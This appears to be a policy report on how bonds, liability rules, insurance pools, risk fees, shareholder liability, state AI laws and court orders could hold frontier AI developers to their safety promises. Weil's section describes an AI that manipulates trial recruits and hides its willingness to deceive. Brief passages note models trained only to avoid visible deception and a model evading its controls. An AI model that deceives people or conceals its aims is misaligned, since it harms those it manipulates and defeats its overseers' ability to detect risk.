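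### Bonds that a developer forfeits by breaking its word

Insurance and catastrophe bonds pay only after harm. If Anthropic cut short its promised 14-day wait, neither would pay unless the new model then hurt someone. A bond that the developer forfeited for the breach itself would cost it money straight away. Bail works the same way, since a defendant who fails to appear in court can lose the money even if the absence injures nobody.

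The difference is large even when a breach is dangerous. Suppose again that a developer would gain $3 billion by skipping promised tests, and that skipping them would create a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. If we ignore the developer's other losses, the bond must be at least the gain divided by the chance of forfeiture to deter the breach.

| What forfeits the bond | Chance of forfeiture after a breach | Bond needed to remove a $3 billion gain |
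|---|---|---|
| Harm, when the breach cannot injure anyone | 0% | No amount is enough |
| Harm, when the breach has a 1% chance of causing a disaster | 1% | $300 billion |
| Breach, with poor inspection | 10% | $30 billion |
| Breach, with an even chance of detection | 50% | $6 billion |
| Breach, with good inspection | 80% | $3.75 billion |

Anthropic could post the $6 billion bond with less than 3% of its cash. If it valued the use of that money at 5% a year, the bond would cost it $300 million a year. A small developer could not afford this but might gain less by cheating, so the law could scale the bond to the size of the model or the revenue at stake. Breaking a six-month pause would be much more tempting, so the earlier example needed $375 billion at an 80% chance of detection, or $65 billion with monthly checks.

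An independent trustee could hold the cash, as with the deposit in the pause example, or a surety company could guarantee payment, as sureties do for Texas oil producers. Unlike an insurer, a surety can demand its money back from the developer after paying. The developer therefore still bears the loss while it is solvent, which limits moral hazard. The surety would probably ask for collateral before guaranteeing billions of dollars.

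The bond would also need a precise trigger. A developer and an inspector could disagree over whether tests were "adequate", but they could easily check whether a named auditor had signed a report before the release date. Even a numerical limit may not be precise enough. When xAI released a coding model that exceeded its limit on dishonesty, it argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. The bond agreement would have to specify which models it covered. It would also have to secure the promise as worded when the developer posted the bond and require notice, perhaps a year, for any change. Otherwise the developer could rewrite the promise just before breaking it and get its money back.

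An arbitrator or regulator, helped by inspectors with access to the developer's records, could decide whether the developer had broken its promise. The forfeited money could go to a public fund that the decision-maker does not control. A 2% chance each year of wrongly losing a $6 billion bond would cost an honest developer $120 million a year on average, so lawmakers should not simply set the bond as high as possible.

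Two legal problems could defeat the bond. Courts are reluctant to enforce agreed sums far above the other side's loss, so a statute would be a safer basis for the bond than a contract. The law would also have to stop developers from insuring against forfeiture, because insurance would pass the penalty to someone else. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that one insurer, QBE, already covers fines under the EU's AI Act, although only for customers that can show they comply with the Act's governance rules.

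Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that insurance and bonds assume a harm can be paid for afterwards, which is not true of an existential catastrophe. The objection is sound for bonds that pay out when harm occurs. But a bond that a developer forfeits for breaking a safety commitment can deter it before a catastrophe, provided someone detects the breach in time. Such a bond does not address dangers that the commitment didn't cover.

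### Proposals and laws by December 2026

No American law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophe or post a safety bond appears to have passed by the start of December 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of AI laws and bills up to June, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones, close to existing industry practice, had become law.

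The main proposals since then rely on other tools. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for disasters that kill at least 100 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The institute says no insurer could absorb the largest failures, and its summary of the bill lists no duty to carry insurance. A developer with few assets could therefore owe the full damages and pay almost none of them. In September, senators were discussing government audits and a duty to take reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would require tests, published safety plans and outside evaluators. The summary does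 not mention insurance.

In 2020, the European Parliament asked for a law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance. The European Commission left this requirement out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed in 2022. It later withdrew the directive, and the Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

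David Sacks has suggested that insurance could strengthen the voluntary White House accord without a new law. According to Hindustan Times, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover a company's directors and executives against personal lawsuits over a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the accord. Limited liability does not protect directors and executives from claims over their own conduct, so the threat of losing cover would affect them personally. But it would also give executives a reason to discourage staff from reporting safety problems.

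## Proposals to charge for harm that no developer could pay

Even a developer that kept every promise could cause a disaster it could not pay for. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster at Anthropic, victims would receive $164 billion. The other $836 billion is residual harm, the damage beyond what the responsible developer can pay. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, and if he is right, a law that ignored residual harm would fail to address most of the danger.

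Courts could charge for harm too large for any developer to pay for by adding it to the damages for smaller accidents. A developer's rivals could share the cost, the government could collect a fee in advance, or shareholders could pay with their own money.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. If an AI system caused harm the developer could pay for but could easily have caused far more, the developer would owe punitive damages for the larger risk as well as compensation for the injuries. In his example, an AI system recruiting patients for a drug trial manipulates people into joining when honest methods fail, and some suffer terrible side effects. A more cunning system might have hidden its willingness to deceive until it could do much greater damage.

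*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* proposes that developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion. No court could collect $10 trillion after the catastrophe, so damages in smaller cases would have to make the developer expect to pay $1 billion. If the release also carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident the developer could pay for, the award in that accident would have to be $100 billion.

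An award of that size could itself bankrupt the developer. The next table shows what a developer with $50 billion would pay on average, depending on how common payable accidents are.

| Payable accidents for each catastrophe | Chance of a payable accident | Award needed | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 100 | 1% | $100 billion | $500 million |
| 10 | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $50 million |

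Without punitive damages, the developer would expect to lose only $5 million from the catastrophe. Even in the last row, it would pay ten times that with them. The plan can therefore do a lot of good without charging the full $1 billion. But it does nothing about a danger that comes without warning. Weil accepts this, and says that if near misses turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to approve models in advance, as they approve drugs.

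He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted his talk in February. That would raise the amount a court could collect, but no insurer sells coverage close to $100 billion.

The plan would also need a large change in American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would apply them to developers that had been neither malicious nor reckless. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, that guideline would allow about $90 million in punitive damages, less than a thousandth of the $100 billion in the example.

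Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that courts would have to guess how closely a small accident was related to a catastrophe. He thinks their estimates would vary so much that developers might find it more reliable to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Many cases would never reach a verdict, since most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers and not in expert investigations, according to Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. A developer facing a possible $100 billion award would still pay more to settle, but the case might end without anyone having worked out how dangerous its model was.

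A developer might also prevent the near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. For example, it could train a model to avoid small, visible deceptions while leaving the model's underlying aims unchanged. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes this danger. He proposes that courts give heavy weight to whether precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That rule is sensible, but judges and juries would have to settle a question that divides AI researchers.

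Large penalties for near misses would also give developers a reason to hide them. In November 2026, officials on the president's AI task force instead recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). A law could both penalize near misses and encourage disclosure by reducing the award against developers that report an accident promptly and increasing it against those that conceal one.

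### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, the other leading developers should pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, under a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states already do something similar with insurers, which help pay a failed competitor's policyholders.

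Suppose one of five developers causes a $500 billion disaster and can pay $200 billion. The formula assigns the other four 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the remaining $300 billion, so each owes between $30 billion and $120 billion. They would have a strong reason to prevent the disaster. If its chance was 1%, halving it would save them $1.5 billion together on average. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on common practices and audits, and perhaps insure each other, as many large American law firms do.

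Friedman's plan would not change the $200 billion that the careless developer stands to lose, so any improvement has to come from pressure by its rivals. But rivals cannot dismiss its managers or stop it from releasing a model. They could refuse to share research with it or to insure it, but those threats may not matter much to a company that expects to win the race. The plan would work better if the law gave the group the right to inspect its members and charge unsafe ones more.

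Free-riding would weaken the pressure further. If a proper inspection of the careless developer cost $1 billion, the four rivals together would gain by paying for it. But the rival with the largest share would save only $600 million, so none would pay alone. A joint inspection body could solve this by charging every member.

Rivals that share the bill for an accident might also collude. They could agree to delay products and raise prices in the name of safety, or set standards that only large companies could meet. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive an antitrust challenge but suggests that Congress exempt them to remove doubt. A broad exemption would also make collusion easier. The developers would also want the company responsible for an accident to win in court, because the rest would pay if it lost. They might help it hide evidence or argue that nobody could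 have foreseen the accident. A duty to report accidents to a regulator would make that harder.

Friedman gives more attention to moral hazard. He would normally have rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer had exhausted its own money. He is not sure this is always best, because bankruptcy could send the developer's staff and models to a less scrupulous company or interrupt important safety work. In such cases, the rivals could pay earlier, as a loan that the developer must repay.

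Pooling also has a limit, because a large enough catastrophe would exceed the whole group's assets. Suppose the other four developers have $1.2 trillion between them. In a $10 trillion catastrophe, the group would pay $1.4 trillion, or 14% of the harm, and every member would be bankrupt. The true figure would probably be lower, since a catastrophe that frightened customers away from one developer's models would frighten many away from the others' too.

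### The Price-Anderson Act

The American nuclear industry has pooled its liability in this way for decades. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear power on their own. Each plant now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every American reactor must contribute up to roughly $158 million per reactor, in annual instalments. The insurance and the contributions together come to about $16 billion.

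The Act also caps the industry's liability at $16 billion. If damages exceeded that, Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan cost roughly $200 billion, more than 12 times the American cap.

The nuclear precedent shows that competitors will accept a duty to pay for each other's accidents, at least in return for a cap on liability. It is weaker evidence that they would actually pay, since no accident has yet been expensive enough to trigger that duty. Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island. AI developers may also find it harder to cooperate than nuclear operators, who inspect each other but share a federal regulator and seldom compete directly for customers.

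Trout draws on the Act when he recommends strict but limited liability for developers. Weil rejects the cap for AI, arguing that a cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but not if it is mainly meant to prevent catastrophes. Governments know how to make reactors safe by regulation, so they can accept a weaker financial incentive there, but they have no equivalent rules for AI.

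Weil is right about a liability cap near the nuclear level of $16 billion. Anthropic has $230 billion in cash and can pay far more than that, so the cap would give it the incentives of a much poorer company. A cap above the value of everything a developer owned would not weaken its incentives in this way, but the developer would also benefit little from it.

### Fees paid before a disaster

Trout's 2024 plan would collect the money before anyone knew whether a disaster would happen. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would compensate the victims of a disaster. The plan would work as follows:

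1. A government agency estimates the cost of various kinds of disaster.
2. At regular intervals, perhaps yearly, it asks independent experts, insurers and the developers themselves how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power.
3. It scores the answers and pays people according to their scores.
4. It multiplies the estimated probabilities by the costs and fixes a schedule of fees until the next survey.
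5. A developer pays the fee before it trains a model.

If experts put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $1 billion. The government could collect it without winning a lawsuit or waiting for a near miss.

A fee that reflected each developer's precautions would correct both decisions that Shavell's firm gets wrong. The $2 billion precaution in the earlier example would halve the risk and so cut the fee from $10 billion to $5 billion. Even a developer with only $100 billion would therefore take the precaution if it trained the model. But the model would then cost $7 billion in fees and precautions and earn only $4 billion, so the developer would not train it. The fee would deter the developer even if a catastrophe would destroy the government too, although nobody would then receive compensation.

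The probabilities are hard to determine. Developers know most about their models but would save money by understating the danger, and independent experts might not bother to think hard. Trout proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

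Suppose experts must say whether the chance of a disaster is above or below 1 in 1,000. On average, they predict that 25% will answer "above", but 40% do. Prelec's formula scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, using a geometric average of the predictions. Experts who answered "above" score log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and those who answered "below" score log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. Experts also earn points for predicting the others' answers accurately.

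The method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An engineer who has watched a model evade its controls will suspect that other engineers have seen the same thing. She will therefore expect "above" to be more common than the average person predicts, so giving that answer will maximise her expected score. The method can score answers without waiting for a disaster, which makes it attractive for events that have never happened. But honest answers can still be wrong, and the method does not correct a mistake that most experts share.

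It also works only if people expect most of the others to be honest. Trout would therefore have independent experts make up the great majority of those surveyed, fine anyone who colluded, and reward whistleblowers. To deal with developers' conflict of interest, he would either pay very large rewards for good scores or ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Under the second option, a developer's answers would affect only its competitors' fees, so it could gain by exaggerating the danger.

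Small disagreements about probability would also change the fee a lot. If experts raised their estimate of the chance of the $10 trillion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the fee would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion, and a developer would have good reason to dispute it. AI experts disagree by much more than that. In a 2023 survey cited by Friedman, the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or higher.

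The fee must also depend on how careful the developer is. Trout points out that the government once charged nuclear plants for its insurance at a fixed rate per unit of power output, so an operator could pay less by building a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully. Trout's recommendation that fees depend on computing power could repeat this mistake unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions. If it did, a developer could get a lower fee by promising a safeguard and then drop it after training the model, so the government would need inspectors and a penalty at least as large as the discount.

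Trout would spend the fees on safety research, partly by matching what developers gave. Under a formula called quadratic financing, a project would receive $16 million in total if four developers each gave it $1 million, but only $4 million if a single developer gave it $4 million. The matching favours research that helps several developers, which each would otherwise leave the others to fund.

### Making shareholders pay

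The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a more radical change in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). If a company could not fully pay its accident victims, its shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their holdings. Lenders and suppliers could not collect from shareholders this way, because they can negotiate their own protection. Each shareholder would owe only a fixed fraction of the shortfall, so investors would not need to monitor each other's wealth.

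In the $500 billion disaster at Anthropic, victims would collect $128 billion from the company and be owed another $372 billion. Anthropic has about 13.4 billion shares, so shareholders would owe about $28 per share. Someone who bought one share at $83 could lose $111. A fund that owned 1% of the company would owe $3.7 billion.

The main benefit of making shareholders liable for a developer's accidents would come long before any disaster, because investors would pay less for shares in a careless developer. Managers who wanted to raise money cheaply, or who held shares themselves, would therefore have a reason to be careful. Common Dreams starts from a similar idea, that limited liability is a privilege the state grants on the premise that a company's harms are insured, regulated or otherwise compensated. That premise does not hold for a frontier developer if its harms are not covered in any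 of these ways.

Collecting the money from a listed company's owners would be difficult. A person with ten shares would owe $280, less than the cost of suing them. Some shareholders would live abroad or have no money. In the $5 trillion cyberattack that Dean Ball imagined, shareholders would owe nearly $360 a share, and many people with a few hundred shares could not pay. Large funds and the technology companies that have invested in Anthropic could pay much more, and collecting from them alone might recover most of the money.

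Shares might also move to investors whom courts could not reach, an objection that Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, raised in 1992. An offshore fund that expected never to pay would value the shares more highly than an American pension fund would, and outbid it. The share price would then stop reflecting the risk. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring large shareholders to post security, but that would make it harder for developers to raise capital.

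Shareholders might also sell just before the claims arrived. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims first sued or when managers first realised that lawsuits were very likely, whichever came first. This rule would stop most investors from escaping liability after a sudden AI disaster, but an employee who knew that the company had skipped a test could still sell months before the disaster.

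California made shareholders liable for company debts in proportion to their holdings until 1931, and companies there still raised capital. The economist Mark Weinstein found no clear sign that share prices rose when the state introduced limited liability. This evidence is somewhat reassuring, but investors in those companies did not face claims of hundreds of billions of dollars.

The proposal is easier to apply to a developer inside a larger company. Under it, if Alphabet kept its AI business in a wholly owned subsidiary, Alphabet would owe whatever the subsidiary could not pay. Alphabet would be the only shareholder to sue, and it would control the subsidiary's managers. In the *Bestfoods* study, plants polluted more after their parent companies gained protection from liability, which is a good reason to expect that making parents liable would change behaviour.

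### Calls for a government backstop

Some industry officials want the government to cover the largest claims instead, Hindustan Times reported in its version of the Wall Street Journal article. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare such a backstop but delay it until there is enough data on AI accidents. CSIS also describes a plan outlined by insurers, brokers and researchers, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each developer would cover about $500 million privately, an industry pool would cover the next tens of billions, and the government would back both. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes private insurance, an industry pool and federal support.

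A backstop would help victims, but its effect on safety depends on the size of loss at which it starts and whether developers pay for it. The next table covers the developer with $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster.

| Arrangement | Developer's average cost | Value to it of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Free backstop for harm above $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
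| Free backstop for harm above $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| Backstop above $100 billion, with a fee based on risk | $10 billion | $5 billion |

A free backstop that started only after the developer had lost everything would not change its incentive to prevent harm, but one that started earlier would sharply reduce it. The insurers' sketch could have this effect if the developer owed nothing beyond its own contribution, as under Price-Anderson. In a $20 billion pool shared equally by five developers, that contribution would be $4 billion, less than 2% of Anthropic's cash.

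According to the report that CSIS relies on, the American backstop for terrorism insurance, which Congress created in 2002, works in practice as a subsidy and has encouraged carelessness. Insurers pay no premium in advance for this protection. CSIS prefers the nuclear model because the industry pays for damage before the government does. That protects taxpayers, but a developer that pays a flat contribution still gains nothing from being safer than its rivals.

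Trout makes a better argument for government insurance. No government can convincingly promise to abandon the victims of a catastrophe or let a vital industry collapse, so developers already have an unwritten guarantee for free. Charging for it openly would give them a stronger incentive to prevent catastrophes.

The Trump administration says it prefers to rely on liability. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that developers should not get "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said they were asking for a waiver in return for slowing down. But the waiver Amodei had requested was narrow. It covered safety discussions between competitors and would not have excused a developer from compensating anyone. Eastland (2026) also reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens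 Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough to hold developers responsible, since courts have rarely decided how to divide the blame between a developer and the user of its model.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI supported a broader exemption in an Illinois bill that would protect developers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. Anthropic opposed the bill, and one of its officials told Fortune that legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Under such a law, a developer that was merely careless would owe nothing for a catastrophe, so its rivals and shareholders would have no unpaid damages to cover. Trout's fee would still apply, because the government would have collected it before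 the model was trained.

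## Laws and court orders that do not depend on the developer's assets

Insurance, bonds and fees all make it more expensive to break a promise. Some critics would instead give somebody the power to stop the developer. A promise needs no money behind it if the developer cannot break it. On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent approval. He argues in his motion that AI developers "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), an allusion to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

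### Making a developer pay or making it stop

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguish three kinds of legal rule in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a liability rule, anyone may violate a right if they pay the damages a court sets. Under a property rule, they need the consent of the right's holder, who can name any price or refuse. An inalienability rule forbids the act even if the holder agrees. Damages for accidents follow a liability rule, and injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, follow a property rule. A ban on selling unapproved drugs works like an inalienability rule because patients cannot waive it.

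A developer's limited assets matter most under a liability rule, because only that kind of rule relies on the developer's ability to pay. In the earlier example of a six-month pause, the rival expected to recover only $104 billion in court after a breach, so it would probably have accepted $110 billion to end the pause early. Suppose ending the pause would cost the rival $400 billion. If a court would order the developer to stop training, the rival could refuse any offer below $400 billion. The developer would not pay that much for a $300 billion gain, so the pause would hold.

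A court can punish a company that disobeys an injunction with daily fines, and it can jail managers until they comply. The company's assets limit how much it can be made to pay, but the threat of jail doesn't depend on them. A federal court's order also binds outsiders who know of it and help the company break it, so a cloud supplier that kept running training the order prohibited could be in contempt too. Bankruptcy gives the company little protection, because American law lets a government keep enforcing safety rules against a bankrupt company, though the government can't collect money from it in the usual way.

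A developer's lack of assets can even help a plaintiff get an injunction against it. American courts normally grant an injunction only if damages would be an inadequate remedy. In *Roland Machinery v. Dresser* (1984), Judge Richard Posner listed reasons damages might be inadequate, including the risk that the defendant will be insolvent before the plaintiff can collect.

A court can stop a violation only after someone notices it. Suppose a developer would earn $3 billion by releasing a model three months before finishing its promised tests. If a court halted the release after nine days, the developer would still have earned about $300 million. The order would limit the danger, but the developer would be no worse off for having broken its promise. A court order also cannot recall a model that thieves have already copied.

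Calabresi and Melamed thought the law must punish a thief by more than the value of what he stole. Otherwise he could take anything he was willing to pay for, and a property rule would turn into a liability rule. A fine smaller than the gain from a breach would likewise let a developer pay for the breach and still profit.

### Four laws and their fines

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315). All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

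The last column of the table compares each fine with Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

| Law | Who can seek or impose fines | Position in December 2026 | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
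| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Commission able to fine since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |

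The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework describing how they handle ten matters, including testing for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft and managing the risks of models they use internally. A developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or departs from its own framework. An honest and reasonable mistake in a statement is not a violation.

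These fines are too small to deter a valuable breach. If a developer would gain $3 billion by skipping tests and had a 50% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine would cost it $500,000 on average. At those odds, California would have to prove 6,000 violations to remove the gain. An EU fine of 3% of revenue would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $2 billion, or $1 billion on average at the same odds, which is a third of the gain. The state laws therefore depend on companies wanting to obey the law and to avoid the embarrassment of a public case.

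New York's law contains something like a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and addresses, not whether its models are safe. The regulator can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, which is less than Anthropic earns in a second.

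An earlier version of the New York law went much further and prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). The state replaced that text in March 2026. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), which predates the change, reported that courts could also issue injunctions, but Morrison Foerster's account of enforcement under the amended law mentions only fines.

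Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. From January 2028, large developers must pay for a yearly audit of their compliance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Audits should make violations more likely to be detected, but a $3 million fine would not deter a company that stood to gain $3 billion, even if it were certain to be caught.

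The EU law gives officials the most power. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" under the Act must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict sales of a model or have the model withdrawn from the European market. For a developer that expects large European sales, losing the market could cost far more than the fine. These powers mainly concern models offered in Europe, so they are much less useful against a model that an American developer uses only internally.

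### Whether a developer can amend its policy first

California and New York require a developer to follow its published framework, but let the developer rewrite that framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Neither law requires it to wait before acting on the change. A company could weaken its framework on 1 March, on 2 March release a model that the old version would have barred, and explain the change at the end of the month. In practice it might have to explain sooner, because California also requires developers to publish a report with each new model describing the steps they took under their framework.

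A developer can also start with a weak framework. SB 53 requires a company to describe its danger thresholds but not to set them at any particular level, and it sets no point at which a company must stop. Anthropic complies through a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise that appears only in the policy is not part of the framework the state enforces. The ban on false statements is broader and covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

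Even so, these laws let someone other than the developer decide what its commitments mean. With only voluntary promises, nobody could overrule xAI when it decided that its limit on dishonesty did not cover a coding model, or OpenAI when it called its own wording ambiguous. SB 53 allows California's attorney general to ask a judge what a framework requires. The law had taken effect by the time OpenAI's dispute arose in February 2026, but if the state had won, the company would have paid at most $1 million per violation.

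A legislature could fix the amendment problem without writing safety standards by letting developers strengthen their frameworks immediately but making them wait, say, 90 days before a weaker version took effect. A company suddenly threatened by a competitor would then have to keep its old promise for three months, when that promise would be most useful.

EU law depends less on companies' own policies. The AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, so a developer that rewrote its policy would still have that duty. But the Act is less precise than a good company policy, and the Commission and a developer could disagree for a long time about whether a risk was small enough.

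Congress could remove the state duties. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Hindustan Times, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*). The order's tools against state laws include federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have overridden these laws by the start of December 2026.

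SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The federal government could therefore exempt one company from parts of the law by contract, without an act of Congress. Illinois treats compliance with designated federal requirements as compliance with its own law, but a developer that fails to meet those requirements still violates Illinois law, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*.

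### How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

Deception law can turn a broken promise into a binding order. In 2011, the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of misleading users about their privacy. Facebook settled by accepting an order that barred further deception. When the commission found that the company had violated the order, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue and far more than any state AI law allows. But the process took eight years, and Facebook's shares rose on the day news of the fine leaked.

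Negligence law can also give a promise legal force, even if other developers have not adopted the same precaution. American courts can hold a company liable if it undertakes to protect other people, does so carelessly and someone suffers physical harm because they relied on the company. A hospital that stopped checking a model's medical advice because the developer had promised to check it might be able to use this rule. A stranger who had never heard of the promise usually could not, and even a victim who won would collect only what the developer could pay.

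A customer can get firmer protection by signing a contract that includes the safety policy as it stands that day, so that later amendments do not apply. The False Claims Act also lets the federal government recover three times its loss if a contractor knowingly makes a false claim for payment, for instance by certifying safety tests it never ran. That loss depends on what the government paid, so it might be small compared with the danger.

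OpenAI made its most unusual enforceable promises when it restructured in October 2025. Because it had begun as a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to oppose its plan to become a more conventional business. They agreed not to object in return for what OpenAI promised. Its directors must put its mission ahead of shareholders' profits when they decide safety questions, and a safety committee keeps the power to halt a release. The company must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

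These undertakings are harder to abandon than a safety policy because OpenAI gave them to state officials as part of an exchange, and the officials can go to court if OpenAI breaks them. They establish who decides and what the directors must consider, but not how dangerous a model must be before OpenAI holds it back. OpenAI would probably have complied even if the committee approved a dangerous model, as long as it did so in good faith. The attorneys general also had unusual leverage because OpenAI began as a charity. They could not ask Anthropic for similar terms because it was never one.

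Securities law applies more widely once a developer lists its shares. Investors who buy in a public offering can sue over a material false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Their losses depend on the share price, so they can claim damages even if the company's breach of a safety commitment injured nobody.

Suppose Anthropic's prospectus had falsely stated that the company completed certain tests on every model, and that its shares fell to 10% below the $83 offer price when this was discovered. Buyers of the 956 million shares could claim about $7.9 billion. With a 50% chance of discovery, the company would expect to pay about $4 billion, more than the $3 billion gain in the earlier example.

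A company can avoid most of this risk by making few promises and giving many warnings. Courts usually excuse a forecast that comes with specific warnings. Anthropic told investors that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly, so an investor would find it hard to claim later that it had promised otherwise. Courts also tend to dismiss vague assurances as salesmanship, and they might treat Amodei's listing-day promise to take "as long as is necessary" the same way.

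Warnings do not protect a company that makes false statements of fact or describes a danger as only possible when it has already happened. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that, after a fatal crash of a 737 MAX, it had misled investors about the plane's safety.

### Lawsuits to halt development

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Prosecutors had reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. The state alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety).

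In September, the state asked for a temporary injunction that would ban new models without independent approval, stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and stop it from describing ChatGPT as safe. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that the motion quotes Altman telling the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can control them. It also quotes Paul Christiano, a new OpenAI board member, who saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control.

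Florida argues that its consumer protection law requires it to show only a clear legal right to an order, which it can do by showing that it will probably win. Private plaintiffs usually have to show more. Elon Musk asked a federal judge to block OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, arguing that OpenAI was breaking its founding promises. The judge refused in March 2025 because Musk had not met "the high burden required for a preliminary injunction", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Scores Early Legal Win Against Musk Over For-Profit Shift* (2025).

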